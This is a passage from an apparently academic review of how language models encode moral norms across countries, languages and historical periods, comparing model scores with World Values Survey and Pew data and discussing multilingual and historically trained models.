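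These models are tiny by current standards. Also, a single correlation over all topics and countries mixes knowledge of which topics people condemn with knowledge of how condemnation varies by country. In two Qwen models, the correlation was negative at both sizes but closer to zero in the larger one (−0.408 at 500 million parameters and −0.078 at 72 billion). So agreement with people doesn't always decline with size as it did in GPT-2, but the GPT-2 result does show that more parameters don't guarantee closer agreement on every measure.

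The largest survey of size says little about base models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with up to a trillion parameters on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance $D$ between a model's preferences and people's shrank with the number of parameters $S$ as

$$D \propto S^{-0.10},$$

so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. Takemoto preferred tuned models because base models often respond unreliably to conversational prompts, which is exactly the difficulty that comparisons of size have to remove. The trend could therefore come from pretraining, from post-training or from a better grasp of the question. Gains with size also vary by language. Farid and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models did better in most languages, with especially large gains in Arabic and Hindi,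 while the 26-billion Gemma 4 did worse in those two languages than some smaller versions.

A cleaner experiment would use base models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same text in the same order. The Pythia models were built for such comparisons. Each model would be scored on the same moral minimal pairs in two ways, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences and by asking it about them directly. If only the answers to direct questions improved with size, the larger models would mainly be easier to prompt, but if both scores rose together, the larger models would know more about moral norms.

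## Which countries' norms English-language models have learned

Most of the human judgements used in these experiments come from people who answered in English, many of them in North America and Europe. People elsewhere share some of those judgements, such as the condemnation of theft, and disagree about others, such as divorce. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested whether models trained on English text reflect this agreement and disagreement. They compared each model's score for an act in a particular country with what people there say about it, and checked whether the scores vary most on the topics that divide countries most.

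### Adding a country to the prompt

The World Values Survey asks people how justifiable they consider certain acts, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ramezani and Xu used answers from 55 countries on 19 topics, including divorce, homosexuality, abortion, bribery, theft and political violence. They also used a 2013 survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center that asked people in about 40 countries whether eight topics, such as alcohol, gambling and contraception, were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. They rescaled the answers to run from −1 (condemned) to 1 (accepted) and averaged them by country, which gave 1,028 country-topic pairs for the World Values Survey and 312 for Pew.

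For Sentence-BERT, they added the country to the phrase, as in "getting a divorce in Kenya", and projected its embedding onto the moral direction that Schramowski's team had found. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, they used continuation scoring, with "In Kenya getting a divorce is" as the opening and five pairs of endings: always or never justifiable, right or wrong, morally good or bad, ethically right or wrong, and ethical or unethical. If $t_i^+$ and $t_i^-$ are the last tokens of the two endings in pair $i$, and $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ are all the words before them, the score is

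$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log \frac{p(t_i^+ \mid c_i^+)}{p(t_i^- \mid c_i^-)}.$$

The formula suits pairs such as "ethically right" and "ethically wrong", which differ only in the last word. It works less well for one of the five pairs, "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", because both phrases end in the same word. For that pair, the formula compares how likely "justifiable" is after "always" with how likely it is after "never". It ignores how likely the model is to write "always" or "never", so the pair doesn't measure what its wording suggests.

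Ramezani and Xu also asked GPT-3 the survey questions in multiple-choice form, five times for each pair. They used text-davinci-002, which *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) classifies as tuned on human feedback, so only the GPT-2 results come from base models.

### Divorce in a tolerant and a strict country

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) scored the same topics with a similar method. In the World Values Survey, divorce averages −0.150 across countries, with a variance of 0.125 and so a standard deviation of 0.354. A country one standard deviation more tolerant than average would therefore score 0.204, and a country one standard deviation stricter would score −0.504. The scores from GPT-2 Large average 0.121, with a standard deviation of 0.110, so the corresponding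 scores would be 0.231 and 0.011.

| | Survey value | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant country | 0.20 (6.4 out of 10) | 0.23 |
| Strict country | −0.50 (3.2 out of 10) | 0.01 |
| Difference | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The example makes the model look better than it is, because it assumes that the model ranks the two countries correctly. The model's scores also come from log probabilities, which have no fixed relation to a survey scale, so 0.22 and 0.71 aren't strictly comparable. Comparing the variation between countries with the variation between topics, separately on each scale, avoids this problem. Across the five World Values Survey topics that the study lists for GPT-2 Large, national averages on a single topic differ about three times as much as the topics' averages do, whereas in the model's scores countries differ only about half as much as topics. These topics have the largest gaps between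 survey and model, so they exaggerate the contrast, but the model clearly gives the country's name too little weight.

### How much the country's name helps

Ramezani and Xu ran every test with and without a country in the prompt. They also compared the models with the ratings that English speakers recruited online had given for the BERT experiments. These are the correlations from 2023:

| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-3, scored endings | GPT-3, multiple choice |
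|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by English speakers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| World Values Survey, no country in prompt | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| World Values Survey, country in prompt | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Pew, no country in prompt | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Pew, country in prompt | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The drop from the first row to the others reflects differences in the acts being rated as well as in culture. The English speakers rated many acts that nearly everyone agrees on, such as killing people, while the surveys mostly cover contested ones.

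Naming the country in the prompt slightly lowered GPT-2 Large's correlation with the World Values Survey, so the correlation of 0.21 could come entirely from a rough idea of which topics people condemn anywhere. On the Pew survey, naming the country tripled the correlation. Countries disagree more about Pew's topics, with an average variance of 0.138 compared with 0.075 for the World Values Survey, so there is more variation for the country's name to explain. GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from the Pew website, but its scores and rankings of countries differed from the real ones, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

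The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the country. When prompts were worded like "People in Kenya believe getting a divorce is", GPT-2 Large's correlation with the World Values Survey fell from 0.21 to −0.07, and its correlation with the Pew survey fell from 0.47 to 0.19. Ramezani and Xu's main results use the wording that gave the higher correlations.

### Where the errors lie

The models matched survey answers from rich Western countries better than answers from other countries. They also did better for Europe, North America and Oceania than for Africa, Asia and South America. The pattern held when Ramezani and Xu repeatedly drew equal numbers of countries from each group. Ratings in Europe and North America correlate at 0.938, so a model that had learned only North American norms would do well on Europe too.

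Part of the gap may be statistical. Where people condemn nearly all of the 19 topics, the ratings differ little from one another, and a correlation has less variation to pick up. Ramezani and Xu therefore also looked at the direction of the errors. They put the model's scores and the survey answers on a common scale and tested each topic separately, in six combinations of model and method:

| Topic | Error compared with the survey | Combinations (of 6) |
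|---|---|---|
| Abortion | too acceptable outside the rich West | 6 |
| Political violence | too acceptable outside the rich West | 5 |
| Sex before marriage | too unacceptable in the rich West | 6 |
| Divorce | too unacceptable in the rich West | 6 |
| Homosexuality | too unacceptable in the rich West | 4 |

The models underestimated how much Western countries tolerate divorce and premarital sex. This error would be expected if they pulled their estimates for every country towards a common average, but not if they simply applied Western norms everywhere. Pulling estimates towards an average would also make the models overestimate the acceptance of abortion in countries that condemn it.

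Averaging explains the errors on violence less well. GPT-3 also rated a man beating his wife as more acceptable outside the rich West than the survey shows, even though this is one of the topics on which countries agree most. These errors look more like stereotypes, or the effect of news that often mentions some countries together with violence.

### Which topics divide the world

In their second analysis, Ramezani and Xu compared the standard deviation of each topic's ratings across countries with the standard deviation of the model's scores. In the World Values Survey, countries disagree most about sex before marriage and homosexuality, and least about theft and violence against other people.

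GPT-2 did surprisingly well here, with a correlation of 0.734 for the medium-sized version and 0.579 for the smallest. Sentence-BERT reached 0.618. GPT-3 showed no significant correlation and rated theft as more controversial than abortion. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 19 topics. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.579 runs from about 0.17 to 0.82. No model had a significant correlation on Pew's eight topics.

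*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* did not reproduce this result. On the same 19 topics, it reports a correlation of −0.195 for the medium GPT-2 and no significant correlation for any of its five small models. One likely reason is that it averages over both prompt wordings. In Ramezani and Xu's data, the medium model's correlation was 0.734 with one wording but −0.357 with the other, "People in Kenya believe".

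Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues also had the models complete statements about whether people in two countries judge a topic similarly or differently. All five models were right 49 to 51% of the time on the World Values Survey topics, which is about chance. GPT-2 Large gave the same answer nearly every time.

### Replications with other models

Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, set out to replicate the country-by-country results. Part of the same group repeated the exercise in 2025 with 20 models. Only the 2025 study averaged over both wordings, and the other figures come from the "In Kenya" wording. GPT-2 Large appears in all three studies:

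| Study | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Ramezani and Xu, 2023 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2024 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025 | 0.01 | −0.26 |

The model and the surveys are the same, so the difference must come from the method. The choice of endings alone can change the sign of the correlation. For the smallest GPT-2 on the World Values Survey, Papadopoulou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 with the endings "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", but 0.14 with "ethically right" and "ethically wrong".

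Both later studies also replaced missing answers to the World Values Survey with 0 on a scale that starts at 1. This was meant to stop missing answers from distorting the averages, but it counts everyone who declined to answer as stricter than "never justifiable". If nine people in ten average 4 and the tenth doesn't answer, the country's average drops to 3.6. People may well decline most often on sensitive topics in conservative countries, which would exaggerate the differences between countries.

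The best of the 2024 models was BLOOMZ-560M, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.29 on the World Values Survey, but its developers had tuned it on instructions. Larger models tested in 2025 gave mixed results. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, a base model, scored −0.048. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B, which Mohammadi and colleagues list without an instruction-tuned label, scored 0.161 and −0.329, and Llama 2 scored as low as −0.602 on Pew. A model with no relevant information should score about zero, so a strongly negative correlation suggests that the model's probabilities track some factor that is negatively related to approval. One possible factor is reporting bias, since hardly anybody writes that theft is wrong in a particular country.

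The average errors by topic show the same pattern, with some of the largest on topics where people agree most. Across all the 2025 models, including tuned ones, the average error was 0.95 for political violence and 0.84 for theft, but only 0.39 for divorce.

No base model in these comparisons is newer than the Llama 3 and Falcon 3 generation, so the figures describe the method and older models better than current ones. Newer surveys cover far more of the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who judged how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours are in each of 10 situations. The finding in its title agrees with the earlier evidence of flattening. On average, 70% of the participants in each society were students, so the study compares the models mainly with young, educated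 people.

### Fine-tuning on the survey answers

Ramezani and Xu also tried to teach the smallest GPT-2 the norms it lacked by training it on about 82,000 sentences made from individual answers, such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable." In separate runs, they held back a random fifth of the country-topic pairs, 11 whole countries or four whole topics, and tested the model on those. The last column shows the model's correlation with English speakers' ratings after training, compared with 0.80 before.

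| Held back | Survey correlation before | Survey correlation after | English speakers' ratings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 11 countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 4 topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Training on the smaller Pew survey lowered the match with English speakers further, to between 0.61 and 0.67. Ramezani and Xu see a trade-off between representing many cultures and representing English-speaking norms. The fine-tuned model was more accurate for every group of countries, though it still did better on Western ones.

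The gain for unseen countries is limited evidence that the model learned something general, because it had seen every topic during training and could do well on a new country by repeating the topic's average from the other 44. That average would have been a useful baseline. The gain on unseen topics is better evidence, but it comes from only four topics.

The loss may also have little to do with culture, because training a small model on tens of thousands of nearly identical sentences can damage abilities unrelated to what the sentences say. If training on American answers alone lowered the correlation with English speakers' ratings just as much, repetition would be the better explanation.

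*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) raises a similar doubt with a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the World Values Survey improved the base model's performance on other cultural tasks but worsened the instruction-tuned version's. Both versions gave far fewer invalid answers after training, so much of the base model's gain probably came from learning to give valid answers. However, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found that training on a much larger set of opinion polls improved predictions even for groups and topics outside the training data, so models can learn something general from surveys if they are trained on enough of them.

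### Which Americans a base model resembles

A country's average hides disagreement among its people. Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American polls, on subjects from abortion to automation, and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their measure of alignment for a question with $N$ ordered answers is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

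where $W$ is the average number of steps by which the model's distribution of answers would have to move to match the group's. Identical distributions score 1. Four of the models were base models, as far as their developers' descriptions reveal:

| Group | ada | davinci | j1-grande | j1-jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
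| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.797 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.814 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.780 | 0.785 |

All four models came closest to people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the models resemble one another because their developers trained them on similar snapshots of the internet.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey and found that the answers depended heavily on how the options were ordered and labeled. The models clearly favored whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models gave almost equal probability to every answer, regardless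 of the question or the model's size.

A model that answers at random will look most like the group whose members disagree most with one another. Suppose that poorer people split 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and richer people split 80 to 20. A model that answers 50–50 has an alignment of 0.95 with the poorer group and 0.70 with the richer one, even though it has no information about either. In the Pew polls, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics are the groups whose answers come closest to an even split. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues found badly represented, are furthest from it.

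This undermines the demographic reading of the base-model results. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their findings survived reordering the answers, but that can't rule out the alternative, because the ranking of groups stays the same either way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern for about 60 national populations on questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global polls, so multiple-choice surveys can't show which country a base model resembles either.

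Reports that base models are politically neutral need the same caution. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), David Rozado found base models comparatively neutral on political tests. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), six of seven base models, including a Qwen model pretrained mainly on Chinese text, were close to neutral on a measure of how much they favour China. Both results could mean that opposing views in the pretraining text balance out, or that base models have no stable answers to questions of this kind.

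### Too little text or text by outsiders

Ramezani and Xu leave open why the models do worse outside the West. English text may contain too little about some countries' norms, or what it does contain may come mostly from outsiders. For example, a model that learned about marriage in Kenya from an American journalist rather than an English-language Kenyan novelist would absorb an outsider's view.

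The two explanations predict different errors. If the model saw too little text about a country, naming that country should hardly change the model's score, so every country would end up near a common average. The errors on divorce, abortion and premarital sex fit this. If outsiders wrote the text, naming the country should change the score, but towards whatever foreigners find worth reporting. The errors on political violence fit this better, because foreign news covers coups and bombings more than it covers the people who condemn them. Each explanation is probably right for different topics.

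*AtlasNLP* (2026) mapped which countries produce language research datasets and which countries those datasets describe. Datasets made in China and India are mostly about the country where they were made, whereas the United States produces many about other countries. This is only indirect evidence of who writes about whom in pretraining text, but English web text may well have a similar imbalance. India, Nigeria and Kenya all have large English-language presses, so researchers could train one small model on a country's local newspapers and another on foreign coverage of that country, then compare both models with the survey.

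*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) attributes the cultural positions of models more to the test than to their training text. It placed models on a standard map of the world's cultures, using ten survey questions in English. Every model that could be placed, including three Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese, landed in the half associated with self-expression, where Western countries cluster. A model adapted to Arabic culture could not be placed from its answers. If training text determined a model's position, the Qwen models should have landed closer to China. But this argument is weakened because the Qwen models also learned from a great deal of English, and English questions may draw mainly on that part of their training.

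## Moral norms across languages in multilingual models

A model trained on English can at best reproduce what English text contains about other countries. A multilingual model also learns from what people write in their own languages, so it could in principle reproduce Czech norms in Czech and Arabic norms in Arabic. But it processes every language with the same parameters, and developers usually have far more text in English than in any other language. *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) therefore raised the possibility that the model might instead apply norms from English to languages with less text, or develop random beliefs in those languages.

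If the model has learned each community's norms, its scores in Czech should match the judgements of Czech speakers, even where Czech and English speakers disagree. If English dominates, its scores in different languages should be more alike than those of models trained separately on each language. If its scores are random, they would not match any group's judgements.

### The moral direction in five languages

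In their longer study, Hämmerl and colleagues machine-translated the verbs and questions behind BERT's moral direction into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They compared XLM-R, which Meta trained on web text in 100 languages, with five single-language models. The table shows how well the models' scores correlated with the human ratings that Schramowski's team collected online. "Sentence training" means further training on labelled sentence pairs, as in Sentence-BERT.

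| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, no sentence training | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, no sentence training | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language models, no sentence training | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, with sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models, with sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

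Without sentence training, the method fails for most combinations of model and language, so the jump seen earlier in English BERT is a general pattern. Pretraining alone rarely makes the moral contrast the main direction of variation. The amount of text doesn't explain the exceptions. mBERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, which has more text in German than in Chinese, yet the method works for mBERT in Chinese but not in German.

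The high correlations in the last two rows are weak evidence of whose norms the models hold. The raters answered in English, and most lived in five countries where Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese are not main languages. A Chinese score of 0.86 therefore measures agreement with these raters, not with people in China. People everywhere also judge most of the acts in much the same way, so a model with local norms and a model with English norms would both score high.

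### Whether English pulls other languages towards it

The single-language models provide a baseline, since a model trained only on Czech can't have learned its norms directly from English text. The table shows how closely the scores agree across languages.

| Languages compared | Separate models | Within XLM-R | Within an XLM-R trained on translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and English | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
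| Chinese and English | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Czech and English | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Arabic and English | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Average of all ten pairs among the five languages | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

German and Chinese are closer to English within XLM-R than in the separate models, which Hämmerl and colleagues interpret as possible interference from English. But Arabic is no closer, and Czech is slightly further away. Averaged over all ten pairs, the languages within XLM-R agree no more than the separate models do, so these figures don't show a general shift towards English.

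The scores of German lines from film subtitles and their English translations correlated at 0.89 within XLM-R and at 0.78 between the separate German and English models. However, XLM-R and English BERT correlated at only 0.82 on the same English lines. Two models can therefore disagree almost as much within one language as across two, so much of what looks like a difference between languages may be a difference between models.

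Scarce text probably explains the weak result for Czech. The Czech-only model learned from 80 gigabytes of Czech, compared with 4.4 for XLM-R, and matches the human ratings better (0.81 against 0.74). The Arabic-only model had over four times as much Arabic text as XLM-R but did no better. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that Arabic text may express somewhat different attitudes, though they had no ratings from Arabic speakers to check this.

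### Training on translations

The last column of the table shows results for an existing version of XLM-R trained on translated sentences. Given a sentence in another language, the model learned to produce the vector that an English sentence encoder gave its English translation. Whatever the English encoder associates with "divorce" thus becomes the target for the Czech word too. In the earlier paper, Hämmerl and colleagues warned that agreement in this model might reflect the training more than shared norms. Its scores in different languages agree with each other at 0.96 to 0.98, more than the scores in any language agree with the human ratings, and the longer study concludes that training on translations more or less removed cultural differences.

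Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, found a similar cost in a much newer base model, Gemma 12B. They tried four ways of bringing its languages closer together. One trains the model to make the hidden state of a sentence, $h_s$, more similar to that of its translation, $h_t$, than to those of other sentences $h_b$ in the same batch, by minimising

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_s, h_t))}{\sum_b \exp(\cos(h_s, h_b))}.$$

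This raised accuracy on general knowledge in six languages by an average of 2.3%. But all four methods lowered accuracy, by up to 3.4%, on questions whose answer depends on the country, such as what number to call in an emergency. These questions test local facts and customs, so the result supports the finding about norms only by analogy. The mechanism would be the same, though, because a model that gives a question and its translation nearly identical hidden states has little basis for answering them differently.

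### Differences that come from misread words

Hämmerl and colleagues also read the subtitle pairs on which scores differed most, 500 for each comparison. Many of the differences came from XLM-R's handling of single words:

| Line | Single-language model | XLM-R, original line | XLM-R, English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pures Gift (Pure poison) | −0.61 | 0.65 | −0.69 |
| Ich erwürg dich! (I'll strangle you!) | −0.41 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
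| Jste vrah! (You're a murderer!) | −0.97 | 0.38 | −0.77 |
| Ohrožuje vaši budoucnost (He threatens your future) | −0.88 | 0.42 | −0.56 |
| To je opravdu štědré (It's very generous) | 0.50 | −0.46 | 1.00 |

The German word for poison is spelled like the English "gift", and the Czech word for murderer resembles a transliteration of the Russian word for doctor. Several of the misread Czech verbs, including those for threatening and impressing, begin with the prefix "o-". Readers of this table would recognize apparent German approval of strangling as an error, but they could easily mistake the same kind of error for a cultural difference if it involved a contested act such as divorce.

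The scores of the 64 verbs used to build the direction don't show a consistent effect of multilingual training either. Scores varied less between languages within XLM-R than between the separate models for the 35 positive verbs, but more for the 29 negative verbs, and the two effects cancelled out overall.

### Moral questionnaires by country

Hämmerl and colleagues scored the statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire along the moral direction and compared the results with published answers from people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. No model reproduced the average pattern of any country. XLM-R's scores in the five languages were somewhat more alike than those of the separate models, which the researchers call weak evidence that the languages assimilate to one another.

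The human samples were mostly university-educated and left-leaning. In the three Western countries, people also differed more within each country than the national averages differed from each other, so there was little cultural difference for a model to match.

The scores are hard to trust. The models were so sensitive to individual words that the researchers rewrote many of the statements. For example, they changed "It can never be right to kill a human being" to "It can be right to kill a human being" and reversed the sign of the score. The questionnaire also includes a statement meant to catch inattentive people, that it is better to do good than to do bad. Anyone paying attention would agree strongly, but the models' scores ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive.

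Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that multilingual models encode different moral norms in different languages, but that these norms do not necessarily match the differences or similarities between cultures. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first, because word confusions and differences between models could explain much of the variation they found.

### Survey questions in thirteen languages

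Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, used the models' word predictions instead, which requires no sentence training. They took 238 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from Geert Hofstede's survey of national cultures, turned them into sentences with a blank and machine-translated them into 13 languages. One of Hofstede's questions became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …", and they scored it by comparing the log probabilities of "important" and "unimportant". They tested mBERT, XLM-R and the older XLM, all without further training, and matched each language to one country, such as Urdu to Pakistan and Tagalog to the Philippines.

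On the World Values Survey questions, 42 to 51% of the 78 pairs of countries had significantly different scores, depending on the model. But when Arora and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 categories and compared each model's scores with the survey's, none of the 33 correlations was significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate correlation. For ethical values, the category closest to moral norms, the three correlations were only 0.04, −0.02 and 0.03, which don't suggest that the test missed one there.

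The three models' scores on the same ethical questions correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.79. Something other than the opinion of each country's population evidently influenced the scores of all three. It could be a bias in the training text, since a small and unrepresentative group of people writes each language's Wikipedia. It could also be the test sentences, since all three models received the same translations, and a translation that favoured one answer would have pushed them all the same way.

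Machine translation is probably not the whole problem. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) tested mT5, a multilingual base model from Google, on professionally translated World Values Survey questions and again found poor correlations with the survey at all three model sizes.

They then tested whether values move from one language to another. They continued mT5's pretraining on a few thousand sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and asked the questions again in the 13 languages. Training on 2,000 sentences from news or Wikipedia flipped 7 to 35% of the answers, and training on the Bible or the Quran flipped 9 to 43%. Training in Korean, for example, changed answers in Greek and German.

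Only 14% of the flips were specific to one training language, so they are probably not mainly a transfer of values. For a given test language, mostly the same questions flipped whether the new text was Korean or Russian, and neutral Wikipedia text had nearly as much effect as scripture. The model probably had no firm answer to these questions, so almost any further training could change its answers. Choenni and colleagues also suspect that the meaning of the new text was not the main cause. One result suggests that training on a mix of languages helps. After training on all four languages together, the similarities between the model's answers in different languages came closest to the similarities between the real countries, although the answers themselves still matched the survey poorly.

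### What tuned models add

Most newer studies use post-trained models, so they can't show what pretraining alone produced. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, built directions for seven concepts, including commonsense morality and fairness, in 16 languages. Even in Chichewa, which makes up 0.00007% of one model's pretraining text, the smallest version of that model sorted at least 65% of pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing. The model's beliefs in a language with hardly any text are therefore not entirely random, and it has probably carried something over from its other languages. But the researchers translated both the texts and their labels from English, so a model can score well by applying English verdicts in Chichewa, and the test can't show whether it has learned Malawian ones.

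Farid and colleagues avoided this problem with dilemmas that speakers of six languages had judged in their own language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with these judgements was 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models had to follow instructions and reason step by step, and their explanations in Hindi were shorter, so the low scores may reflect weaker language skills as much as missing norms. However, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared Gemma and OpenAI models with the World Values Survey and found that gains in multilingual ability improved the match in some languages, such as Portuguese, but not consistently.

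Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four instruction-tuned models in eight languages, 100 times in each language. The scores depended on both the language and the model, and Aksoy concludes that the models don't impose English norms on other languages. But most comparisons with English found no significant difference, which would also be expected if English norms had spread. Because all four models were instruction-tuned, the study can't show whether the differences or similarities come from pretraining.

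Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and separately varied the language in which the models had to write their reasoning. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much variance in the verdicts as the language of the dilemma.

### Translated questions and shared languages

Nearly all of these studies translate their test items from English. To measure how much moral meaning is lost in translation, Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had a Claude model translate about 50,000 morally labelled tweets and Reddit posts into Polish. Classifiers recognised the moral foundations almost as well in Polish as in English, though slang and culturally loaded expressions translated less well. Good modern translation therefore keeps the subject of a moral text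 recognisable, but a Polish version of an American tweet about policing is still about an American dispute. Questions that Polish speakers wrote about their own disagreements would better test whether a model had learned Polish norms.

A language is also a poor proxy for a country. Arora and colleagues limited the problem by choosing languages whose speakers live mostly in one country or region, but Bengali, which they matched to Bangladesh, is also the main language of the Indian state of West Bengal. The five languages in Hämmerl's study include English, Arabic and Chinese, which people write in many societies. Arabic text comes from Morocco, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, among others, and a single Arabic score blends their norms. A model that had learned the norms of all four countries could still match none of them, unless the Arabic prompt named the country.

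## Models trained only on historical text

Norms also change within a single language. A model trained on the modern web learns about Victorian norms partly from Victorian books and partly from a large body of later text that explains, mocks or romanticises the Victorians.

Researchers first studied moral change with word embeddings built separately for each period. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* compared words such as "slavery" and "democracy" with lists of virtues and vices and traced how their moral associations shifted over about two centuries. These scores show whether a word has become more closely associated with virtues or with vices, but not what writers thought of a particular act. Schramowski and colleagues scored whole phrases by retraining one encoder on books from different centuries, but that encoder had already learned from modern text. Several groups have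 since avoided this problem by training generative models from scratch on old text alone.

### The models and their sources

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest of these models in *Introducing talkie*. They set its cutoff, the date after which no text should enter the training data, at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works published up to then. Its 260 billion training tokens are less than a twentieth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present their model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. Kocur (2026) trained three small Polish models on one rented graphics card for about $104 (*Wieszcz-XIX*), and Liu (2026) trained a model on Classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*). GPT-1900 was trained on the *Pre-1900 Corpus*, a collection of English books and newspapers.

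| Model | Parameters | Training text | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | up to 1.2 billion | London English, 1800–1875 | Project Gutenberg, Internet Archive |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens of English from before 1900 | books and newspapers |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | Harvard Library books (98%) |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English up to 1930 | books, newspapers, journals, patents, court decisions |
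| Wieszcz-XIX | up to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, 1800–1918 | mostly periodicals |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.3 billion characters of Chinese from before 1840 | two open collections of old texts |

A model's cutoff is the date of its latest training text, and most of the text can be much older. Most of TypewriterLM's corpus dates from the nineteenth century, so a "1913" model has mainly absorbed the norms of earlier generations. Another project, Ranke-4B, includes models trained with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which could help show when a particular moral judgment changed.

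### Why not ask a modern model to play a Victorian

If a chatbot asked to answer like a Victorian condemns divorce, the condemnation may come from Victorian sermons, a modern textbook about those sermons or novels set in the period. Post-training may also have softened it. A model trained on no text from after the period can only have learned the norm from the period's own writing or generalised it from that writing.

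Kocur's work on spelling shows how hard it is to remove later habits with a prompt. Before 1918, Polish print often spelled a common ending "-cya", which later rules replaced with "-cja". Two modern Polish base models used the newer form 96% and 99% of the time. Adding a 1905 newspaper heading in the old spelling made almost no difference. After four real passages in the old spelling, they still used the newer form 45% and 77% of the time, compared with 3% for the largest Wieszcz-XIX model. Modern values may be just as hard to remove, although this work measured spelling, which is easy to count, rather than morality.

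Builders check whether a model has learned about events after its cutoff by measuring how well it predicts text about them. The usual unit is bits per byte, the prediction error that pretraining reduces, counted in bits and divided by the text's length in bytes. A higher figure means the text is harder for the model to predict. For short descriptions of historical events, Luo and colleagues measured 1.14 bits per byte in the base version of Talkie for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. The score of a modern Llama model stayed roughly level across the centuries. When completing a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, the largest Wieszcz-XIX model gave the year as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

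### Twelve moral questions

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, put 12 moral questions to Talkie and to GPT-5.5, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2026. Eight came from Gallup polls first held between 1936 and 1969, and four from the General Social Survey, which began in 1972. The questions concerned:

- family life: paid work for married women, contraception, abortion, spanking and interracial marriage
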